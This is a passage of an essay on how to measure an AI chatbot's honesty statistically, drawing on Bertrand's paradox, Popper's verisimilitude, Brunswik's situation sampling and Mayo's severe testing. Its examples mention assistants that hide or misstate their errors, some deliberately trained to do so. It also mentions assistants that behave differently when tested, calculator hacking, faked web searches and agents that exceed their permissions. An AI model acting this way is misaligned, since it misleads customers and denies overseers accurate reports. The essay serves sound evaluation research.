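| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | The point falls within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

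One procedure gives equal chances to points on the circle, another to distances from the centre, and another to points inside the circle. The word "chord" doesn't determine which of these should be equal. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer is 1/2 for someone who throws long straws at a small circle from a distance, because that person can't aim precisely enough to favour any position. The question has one answer in that case because a physical process determines the probabilities.

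The same problem arises when an evaluator generates test messages. Suppose the chatbot fails on every message of more than 100 words and on no others, and the evaluator wants random messages of up to 1,000 words. If every length from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, the chatbot fails 90% of the time. If each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 words) is equally likely, it fails 33% of the time. For a claim about ordinary use, the evaluator can take the lengths from customers' messages in the log.

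A log is less useful for choosing a temptation to lie at random. The evaluator could vary how much the truth would cost the company, how likely the customer is to find out, and how strongly the instructions favour a sale, but none of these has a natural scale. A company that wants to know how often its customers hear lies could weight temptations by how often they occur, while a regulator concerned with the worst cases might give more weight to the strongest temptations.

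### Why counting true and false consequences fails

No system is perfectly honest, so "this system is honest" is almost certainly false if it covers every answer. The company wants to say that the claim is nearly true. Peirce thought that testing predictions could show at most that a theory is "very much like the truth", as the transcription on FromThePage puts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that some falsehoods seem closer to the truth than others, so sorting statements into true and false is not enough.

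A natural way to measure a theory's closeness to the truth would be to count its true consequences. In the early 1960s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed a definition along these lines. He defined theory B as closer to the truth than theory A if B has all of A's true consequences and no false ones that A lacks, and also has an extra true consequence or avoids one of A's false ones.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that by this definition no false theory can ever be closer to the truth than another. Suppose B is false, and let *f* be one of its false consequences. There are two ways in which B might improve on A:

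- B might have a true consequence *t* that A lacks. But then "*f* and *t*" is a false consequence of B, and it can't be a consequence of A, because A would then imply *t*. So B has gained a false consequence as well.
- B might avoid a false consequence *g* of A. But "if *f*, then *g*" is true, because *f* is false, and it follows from A, because *g* does. It can't follow from B, because B implies *f* and would then imply *g*. So B has lost a true consequence as well.

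According to a summary by EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, Popper said that he accepted the criticism within minutes and wondered why he had not seen the mistake himself.

Counting consequences instead of comparing them one by one doesn't help. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One chatbot reports that it is cold, rainy and windy, and another that it is cold, dry and still. The first report seems closer to the truth because it has one error and the second has three. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible kinds of weather. A statement is a consequence of the first report if it allows for cold, rainy and windy weather. It can either allow for or rule out each of the other seven kinds, which makes 2⁷, or 128, different consequences, counting statements with the same meaning once. Half of them also allow for the actual weather and are therefore true. The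 same calculation applies to the second report, so each report has 64 true and 64 false consequences.

If a vocabulary can describe only finitely many possible situations, half of the consequences of any false theory are false, no matter how wrong the theory is. An evaluator who drew logical consequences of "this system is honest" at random would therefore find a failure rate of about 50%, whether the system lied rarely or constantly.

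Tichý proposed counting only errors about the basic features, which gives the first report one error and the second three. Miller replied that the result depends on which features are basic. Call weather *Minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. In the first report, the weather is cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which is three errors. In the second, it is cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which is one error. The ranking has reversed, although the weather and the reports are the same.

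Someone who grew up with the new words could find "rainy" just as artificial as we find their words. The new words combine two features, but that person could define "rainy" in the same way, as "hot and Minnesotan, or cold and not Minnesotan".

Philosophers still disagree about what follows from Miller's argument. *O jazykovej závislosti niektorých ocenení pravdeblízkosti*, a Slovak paper, holds that the verdict can't depend on language, because the situation is the same in both languages. Raclavský (2014), in *Derivation Systems and Verisimilitude*, argues that closeness to the truth depends on which concepts a system of reasoning treats as primary and which it derives from them.

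The problem can arise in an ordinary test of honesty. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer, a manager and an auditor whether a parcel has left the warehouse. One evaluator checks whether each of the three statements is true. A second evaluator checks whether the chatbot told the customer the truth, and whether it told the manager and the auditor the same thing as the customer, counting each as a separate check. If the chatbot lies only to the customer, it fails one of the first evaluator's three checks and all three of the second's. If it lies to everyone, it fails all three of the first evaluator's checks but only one of the second's.

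Both checklists are reasonable, and they contain the same information, because anyone who knows the results of one can work out the results of the other. Which count to use depends on what the company wants from the test, not on logic. If each lie does separate harm, for example, the company should count lies.

### The consequences that come to mind

When evaluators can't draw a consequence from a list, they have to think of it. Peirce accepted this limit in his description of qualitative induction (transcribed on FromThePage), in which the investigator deduces as great a weight of predictions as he can conveniently test. Some important predictions occur to nobody at first. For example, physicists realised only later that Maxwell's theory implied the pressure of light. Similarly, before GPT-5.1, hardly anyone would have thought to test for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that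 first appeared with that model.

This does harm because the consequences that come to mind aren't typical of the rest. Developers and evaluators read the same research and news reports, so they tend to think of the same tests. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common situations in which the chatbot might mislead a customer. The developers thought of the 200 most obvious ones and repaired every failure in them. The chatbot still misleads customers in 50 of the other 800 situations, or 5% of all 1,000. An evaluator thinks of 100 situations, of which 95 are among the developers' 200 and five are random ones from the rest. The chance that the chatbot passes all 100 tests is 72%. If the evaluator drew the 100 situations at random from all 1,000, the chance would be less than 0.5%.

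Imagination can also bias the result in the other direction. An evaluator who has just read about a chatbot that threatened its operators may write 50 tests for threats and none for vague answers about delivery dates. If the chatbot fails unusually often on the threat tests, the measured failure rate will be too high. In both examples, whether a case comes to mind is correlated with whether the chatbot fails on it, which is the correlation in Meng's identity.

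Writing more tests might not solve the problem, because later tests may differ from earlier ones. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, conjectures that people who write psychological tests usually write their best questions first, and that later questions belong less clearly to the subject and begin to fall into separate groups. If this is right, a result on the first 50 questions does not predict the result on the next 50, even if the same person writes all of them. McDonald offers no data for this, but it is plausible, because new ways to test a trait such as honesty become harder to think of.

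### When the system shapes its own inputs

In a conversation, the system's replies influence what the customer says next, so the population of messages depends on the system. Let *U* be the probabilities of what customers write and *S* the probabilities of what the chatbot replies, each given everything said so far. The probability of a conversation with messages *x*₁, *x*₂, … and replies *y*₁, *y*₂, … is

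*U*(*x*₁) × *S*(*y*₁ | *x*₁) × *U*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *y*₁) × *S*(*y*₂ | *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂) × …

When the company replaces its chatbot, *S* changes. The mix of second messages then changes too, even if the customers and their habits, described by *U*, stay the same.

Suppose the old chatbot always begins by asking for an order number, so 95% of customers' second messages contain an order number and 5% are complaints. The new chatbot answers immediately but is sometimes too brief, so 30% of second messages are complaints. If the new chatbot fails on 10% of complaints and 0.5% of other messages, testing it on second messages from the old log gives a failure rate of about 1%, but its failure rate in use would be 3.35%. Deployment simulation, which has a new model continue old conversations, has the same limitation when it generates only one reply, because the users' messages were still responses to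 the old model.

Mukundan and colleagues argue that past conversations can't identify the process that will produce future messages. That process may depend on users' choices, the model's replies, the interface and the way people work. The log records how customers reacted to the replies they received, but not how they would have reacted to replies the old chatbot never gave. An evaluator can always assign a probability to every possible message, but future customers' messages may not follow those probabilities. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that the average score doesn't guarantee how the chatbot will perform in its intended use if nobody can justify the assumptions that connect the test to future conversations. They allow that a tightly limited task may be an exception. If customers can only choose from a short menu, the chatbot's replies can do little to change what they do next.

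They also cite an experiment that Bean and others published in 2026, with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The models did well when tested alone, but the participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group that used its usual resources. Some users gave the model incomplete information, some models misunderstood them, and some users did not follow good advice. A test that gives the model a complete description of each case would miss these failures.

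The effect can hide the behaviour that an honesty evaluation is meant to detect. A chatbot that states falsehoods confidently gives customers little reason to question them, so its log will contain few conversations in which a customer points out a mistake. If the evaluator samples only those conversations to see whether the chatbot admits its mistakes, the sample will miss the most misleading answers.

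### Items that people write

Psychologists met many of these difficulties when they tried to measure traits such as anxiety. Much of their theory treats the questions in a test as a sample from an endless *domain* of similar questions, which lets them calculate how far a score on 40 questions is likely to be from the score on the whole domain. In 1965 the psychologist Jane Loevinger objected that test writers construct their questions rather than draw them from a population. She argued that we can speak of a population only if we could in principle catalogue its members, and that no principle generates all possible tests.

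McDonald defends domains as the most reasonable foundation for this theory, but agrees that writing questions is not like randomly sampling people. He thinks investigators have to justify assuming that a large enough domain exists for each test. Arithmetic and vocabulary provide a practically endless supply of questions, whereas a test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies has only nine possible questions and one on Haydn's has 104.

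Membership of a domain can also be unclear. McDonald starts with two statements that measure emotional stability, "I often feel tense and jittery" and "I'm an even-tempered person". He says that a statement about coping with one's problems belongs with them, but one about liking most people does not. Psychologists recognise this from what the statements mean. But they could still extend the same starting set in different ways. One psychologist could add situations in which people are alone to a set of questions on anxiety, and another could add situations in which people are in a crowd. Both longer tests would also measure how outgoing people are, but in opposite directions. Similarly, two evaluators building a test of honesty could both start with whether a chatbot admits mistakes and end up with different populations of test cases. One might add tests of whether it tells customers unwelcome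 truths, and the other might add tests of whether it keeps its promises.

Loevinger's objection does not apply to tests whose cases come from an explicit procedure, because the procedure defines a population. Suppose a program combines 50 situations, 40 reasons to lie and 25 styles of writing into 50,000 different prompts. The program supplies the list, the unit and the chance of selection. If the company draws 300 of these prompts at random and the chatbot does not lie in response to any of them, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the chatbot would lie in response to at most 1% of the 50,000.

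The claim is about the program's prompts, but the company wanted to know whether its chatbot is honest. In *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, Linn discusses the same gap in tests that measure people against a fixed standard instead of against one another. Linn argues that a well-defined domain and a sound procedure for generating questions are important but do not guarantee that such a test is valid, contrary to what some people had assumed. Linn adds that the evidence needed depends on the conclusions people want to draw from the scores.

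Suppose the program can produce 80% of the situations in which customers rely on the chatbot's honesty, and produces them in the right proportions. It can't produce the other 20%, such as long conversations in which the chatbot has to admit an error it made an hour earlier. After 300 prompts without a lie, the chatbot could still lie in up to 1% of the situations the program covers and in all of those it doesn't. The upper limit for the whole population is therefore 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8%, and more prompts from the same program can't bring it below 20%. In practice, the company wouldn't know the 80% figure, because estimating it would require a sample of the situations the program leaves out.

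## What can be done when behaviours cannot be sampled at random?

Nobody can randomly sample the consequences of "this chatbot is honest", but an evaluator can randomly sample something else, such as situations, and see how the chatbot behaves in them. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed sampling situations in the 1940s. He accused his colleagues of a double standard, because they worried about whether the people in their experiments were a proper sample but generalised freely to situations they had never sampled.

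*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a 1944 study by Brunswik. Over four weeks, an experimenter interrupted a student at random times during her day, asked her to estimate the size of the object she was looking at, and then measured it. After 180 interruptions, Brunswik could say how well she judged the sizes of things in her daily life without a list of them.

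According to Hoffrage and Hertwig, Brunswik conceded that such a sample may "not be perfectly representative of 'life'", but he thought it more varied than any laboratory design could be. He also admitted that he had not precisely defined the population. What the student looked at depended partly on her interests and mood. Other psychologists objected that situations are impossible, or at least hard, to sample. This objection persists, according to an essay from the Brunswik Society (2022).

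An evaluator can apply Brunswik's method to the chatbot by picking random conversations from its real traffic. This gives a failure rate for those conversations, but the chatbot may have a chance to show the behaviour being tested in only a few of them. Suppose the chatbot makes a mistake in 2% of conversations. In a random sample of 300, it will have a mistake to admit in about six. If it admits all six, the upper limit on the share of mistakes it hides is still 39%.

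### How the choice of questions changed a finding

In a typical experiment on confidence, people choose between two answers to each question and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. Psychologists usually found that people were *overconfident*, meaning that their average confidence was higher than the share of questions they got right. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions partly caused this result. Quiz writers like surprising answers, such as Rome being farther north than New York. Most people judge by clues that usually work, such as a city's climate, and a quiz full of exceptions makes those clues look less reliable than they are.

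Eighty German students answered two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The other asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs of 25 cities, which were drawn at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were 66.7% confident on average but got 52.9% right. On the city questions, they were 70.8% confident on average and got 71.7% right.

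Each of the 25 cities appears in 24 of the 300 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent, and an unusual draw of cities could have distorted the whole result. A second experiment, with 97 new students and a fresh draw of 21 cities, makes this less likely. Overconfidence on the city questions was 1.8 or 3.7 points, depending on the response scale, compared with 16.4 and 14.4 points on the general-knowledge questions.

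Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues had already picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were just as overconfident on those. The researchers took this as evidence that selecting the questions causes overconfidence, whatever the subject. But the result fits Griffin and Tversky's explanation equally well, because those 50 questions were selected for their difficulty.

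One pair of question sets can't settle this, so Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 130 sets of results from many studies:

| Questions | Sets of results | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 95 | 64% | 9 points |
| Randomly drawn | 35 | 72% | 1 point |
| Selected, hard only | 29 | 65% | 10 points |
| Randomly drawn, hard only | 12 | 65% | 5 points |

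At equal difficulty, overconfidence was about half as large with random questions, but it did not disappear. Juslin and colleagues argue that the response scale makes people look overconfident on hard questions. Someone who is guessing cannot report less than 50%, so any inaccuracy in using the scale can only raise their reported confidence. The comparison is weaker because the studies differed in other ways and about half of the random sets came from the researchers' own laboratory.

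Random selection matters in some other experiments but not all. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative cases and in artificial ones. Six reported a difference, and three found none. In one of the six, judges setting bail in San Diego seemed to rely on three factors in invented cases but on only one in real cases.

The city experiment supports a claim about how well students judge the populations of large West German cities. Random selection was possible because somebody had already listed the cities. Nobody can make such a list for general knowledge as a whole or for honesty.

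### Writing a program that generates cases

If no list of test cases exists, an evaluator can write a procedure that produces one. The idea comes from educational testing. In *The Standard Errors of Various Test Statistics When the Items Are Sampled*, Lord (1953) imagined giving the same people many versions of a test, each a random sample of questions from a common pool. In 1968, H. G. Osburn proposed defining the pool explicitly, so that a person's score would be an unbiased estimate of how they would do on the whole pool.

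That same year, Wells Hively and colleagues built such tests for arithmetic. They wrote *item forms*, which are rules for generating all questions of one kind, such as two-digit subtractions that require borrowing. Each test contained one random question from each form. In 1970, John Bormuth suggested that grammatical rules could turn a textbook's sentences into questions, so that the book would define the pool.

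Foster and Palmer, in *Randomly Parallel Tests*, describe Hively's results as mixed. The tests were highly reliable, but there were doubts about how well the scores generalised to the areas of arithmetic they were supposed to represent. (Foster and Palmer work for Caveon, a testing company that promotes this kind of test.)

Suppose the company now lets its chatbot work as an assistant that carries out tasks, and wants to test whether the assistant reports its errors honestly. It writes three lists:

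| List | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 12 | Issue a refund; change an address |
| Error | 8 | Wrong amount; wrong customer |
| Setting | 10 | A manager asks how the task went; the instructions say to protect the company's reputation |

Six of the 96 pairs of task and error, such as a change of address with a wrong amount, make no sense. The other 90, each in ten settings, give 900 combinations. For each trial, a program picks a combination at random and fills in random names, orders and amounts. The assistant then does the task with tools that the company has rigged to cause the error and leave signs the assistant can see. The trial is a failure if the assistant's final report hides or misstates the error.

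Suppose 6 of 300 trials fail. By the exact method, the company can claim with 95% confidence that this version of the assistant would hide or misstate the planted error in at most 3.9% of the cases that the program generates, as judged by the company's grader. The claim doesn't cover errors that are entirely the assistant's own, which it may treat differently from planted ones.

The claim also depends on leaving the program unchanged. A developer who removed combinations that every version of the assistant passes, to save time, would be left with a harder population and a different failure rate. Foster and Palmer cite Jason Millman's 1974 warning that choosing questions by how people have done on them "destroys the random selection process", though Millman did allow testers to remove faulty questions.

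### From ten settings to all settings

Suppose all six failures occurred in the 30 trials where the instructions said to protect the company's reputation. This does not affect a claim about the program's own cases. But if the company wants to treat the ten settings as examples of the many others the assistant could meet, the sample contains only ten settings, however many trials the company runs.

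*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, calculates the added uncertainty. It divides the variance of a score among the features of the test, then divides each part by the number of examples of that feature. If the effects of the features simply add up, the variance of the average failure rate is

σ²(settings)/10 + σ²(tasks)/12 + σ²(errors)/8 + σ²(remainder)/300.

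Results like these suggest that the failure rate varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Suppose it also varies by 2 points between tasks and not at all between types of error. The variance is then 36/10 + 4/12 + 0 + 156/300, or about 4.5, so the standard error is 2.1 points. Running 300 more trials would reduce the standard error only to 2.0 points. Writing ten more settings and dividing the original 300 trials among all 20 would reduce it to 1.6.

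The formula assumes that the ten settings are a random sample of all settings, but somebody thought of them. According to Foster and Palmer, Cronbach and colleagues acknowledged two objections to their own approach: testers usually define the universe of questions only vaguely, and strict random sampling never happens in practice.

### Covering every region

The 2% failure rate in the honesty test also depends on how many settings are on the list. The reputation setting makes up a tenth of the program's cases only because there are ten settings. If the company had thought of ten more settings in which the assistant never hides an error, the expected rate would have been 1%. The same problem affects any test that aims to cover every kind of case.

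In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for AI agents. They divide the possible scenarios into regions by features such as the kind of task, the length of the interaction and the severity of the consequences. For each region, the evaluator estimates how often such scenarios arise in use and how serious a failure would be. The evaluator then chooses scenarios that cover many regions, carry high risks or combine several pressures, and avoids near-duplicates.

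To try out the approach, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios and tested 13 language models as agents. The median model failed 17 of the 22 scenarios about respecting permissions, or 77%. The researchers had deliberately written scenarios that would be hard for modern models, so this figure doesn't show how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use. After the researchers added two safeguards, two of the models passed all 100 scenarios. In a random sample, that result would put an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate, but these scenarios weren't chosen at random, so the result applies only to them.

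To turn coverage into a failure rate, an evaluator has to test random cases within each region and weight the results by each region's share of real use, as with the weekend questions earlier. Without knowing those shares, the evaluator can say only that the overall rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest regional rates.

Suppose the company had decided before the honesty test to report the reputation setting as a separate region. The assistant failed in 6 of 30 trials there (20%) and in none of the 270 trials elsewhere. The overall rate then depends on how many real tasks come with an instruction to protect the company's reputation:

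| Share of real tasks with the instruction | Estimated failure rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |

The upper limits add the two regional limits, weighted by the regions' shares, and allow a 2.5% chance of error for each region. They assume that the program's cases resemble a random sample of the real tasks that go wrong within each region. The company can find the shares in its records, but to check this assumption it would have to compare the program's cases with real errors.

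Qi and colleagues' formula averages the results with a weight for each scenario. They say that weights proportional to how often scenarios occur in use give an estimate of average performance in use. This is correct if every scenario was equally likely to enter the test. If the evaluator had already drawn common scenarios more often, these weights would count their frequency twice. They also point out that giving high-risk scenarios extra weight assesses risk instead of estimating the average. In their experiment, the weights were severity scores from 1 to 5, so the best model's result of 0.153 without the safeguards is not a failure rate of 15.3%.

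### Tests that a dishonest assistant would probably fail

An evaluator can also look for the cases in which a dishonest assistant is most likely to be dishonest, without trying to represent ordinary use. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test *severe* if it would very probably have revealed a specific flaw in a hypothesis, had there been one. Passing such a test supports the hypothesis.

A large random sample can be a severe test. If the assistant hid 1% of the program's errors, 299 random trials would reveal at least one failure 95% of the time. That probability follows from how the program draws its cases. When the evaluator chooses the test instead, the probability has to come from knowledge of how a flawed assistant behaves.

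Asking an assistant "Did you make a mistake?" right after an obvious mistake is a weak test of honesty, because even an assistant that often hides errors may admit that one. A more severe test uses an error that only the assistant could discover and instructs it to protect the company's reputation. If a dishonest assistant would hide such an error 80% of the time, two independent tests would have a 96% chance of catching it at least once.

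In Mayo's reading, Peirce thought that methods of this kind justify induction. Investigators don't have to assume that nature is uniform, as long as their methods would probably expose their mistakes, including mistaken assumptions. Mayo compares this to weighing. Someone who has checked a pair of scales with known weights can trust them with an unknown weight, because the scales work the same way whether or not anybody knows the weight.

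To check an honesty test like this, the company could use assistants it has deliberately trained to hide errors. If the test catches 18 out of 20, the company can claim with 95% confidence that it would catch at least 72% of assistants produced in the same way. But an assistant may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The 20 assistants are also not a random sample of all the ways to be dishonest, so to make a claim about dishonest assistants in general, the company would need to sample flaws at random instead of behaviours.

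Passing the test is evidence that the assistant lacks the flaw, or has it only in a form too weak for the test to detect. Passing does not give a failure rate, because the evaluator chose cases likely to reveal the flaw and nobody knows what share of real tasks resembles them. If the assistant were at least as likely to fail each test as it is to fail a real task, passing would put an upper limit on its failure rate in use, but even 12 independent passes would only lower that limit to 22%.

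### Disputes about severity

Bayesian critics such as Colin Howson object that severity leaves out how plausible the hypothesis was before the test. If 95% of assistants hide errors, even a test that catches 90% of those assistants will pass more dishonest assistants than honest ones. Some bad chatbots passed the zero-failure test in a similar way when most versions were bad. Defenders of severity reply that the share of dishonest assistants is not a measure of how well a particular assistant has been tested. A company deciding whether to release its assistant would want to know both that share and how well its own assistant was tested.

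Evaluators can also disagree about how severe a test is, even if they accept Mayo's definition. One may think that dishonest assistants mostly hide expensive errors, and another that they mostly hide embarrassing ones. A test with an error that is expensive but not embarrassing would then seem severe to the first evaluator and weak to the second.

Peirce's qualitative induction does without random selection. Mayo considers it different from his quantitative induction only in degree, but the difference has a large practical effect on honesty tests. Evaluators who choose their tests must first agree on how a dishonest assistant would behave, while those who draw cases at random from a program can agree on the 95% without settling that question.

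### Reporting both results

The company can use both methods and report the results side by side. Suppose it adds three severe tests, each with a single case, and has tried each of them on 20 assistants trained to have the flaw:

| Test | Trained assistants caught | Result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random cases from the program | – | 6 failures | The assistant hides or misstates at most 3.9% of the program's planted errors, with 95% confidence |
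| An error that nobody else could discover | 18 of 20 | Passed | Evidence that the assistant does not hide such errors |
| An error that it could blame on a customer | 12 of 20 | Passed | Weaker evidence that it does not blame customers |
| A large error together with two small ones | 17 of 20 | Failed | The assistant can hide a large error by reporting only the small ones |

Combining all the results would give 7 failures in 303 cases, or 2.3%, but this is not the failure rate for any population. The company could lower the figure by adding severe tests that the assistant passes, or raise it by repeating the one it fails, without changing the assistant.

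The failed test doesn't contradict the 3.9% limit. The program plants one error at a time, so none of its cases could have shown the assistant reporting small errors to hide a large one. The company can add combinations of errors to the program and draw a new random sample to estimate how often the assistant does this among the new cases.
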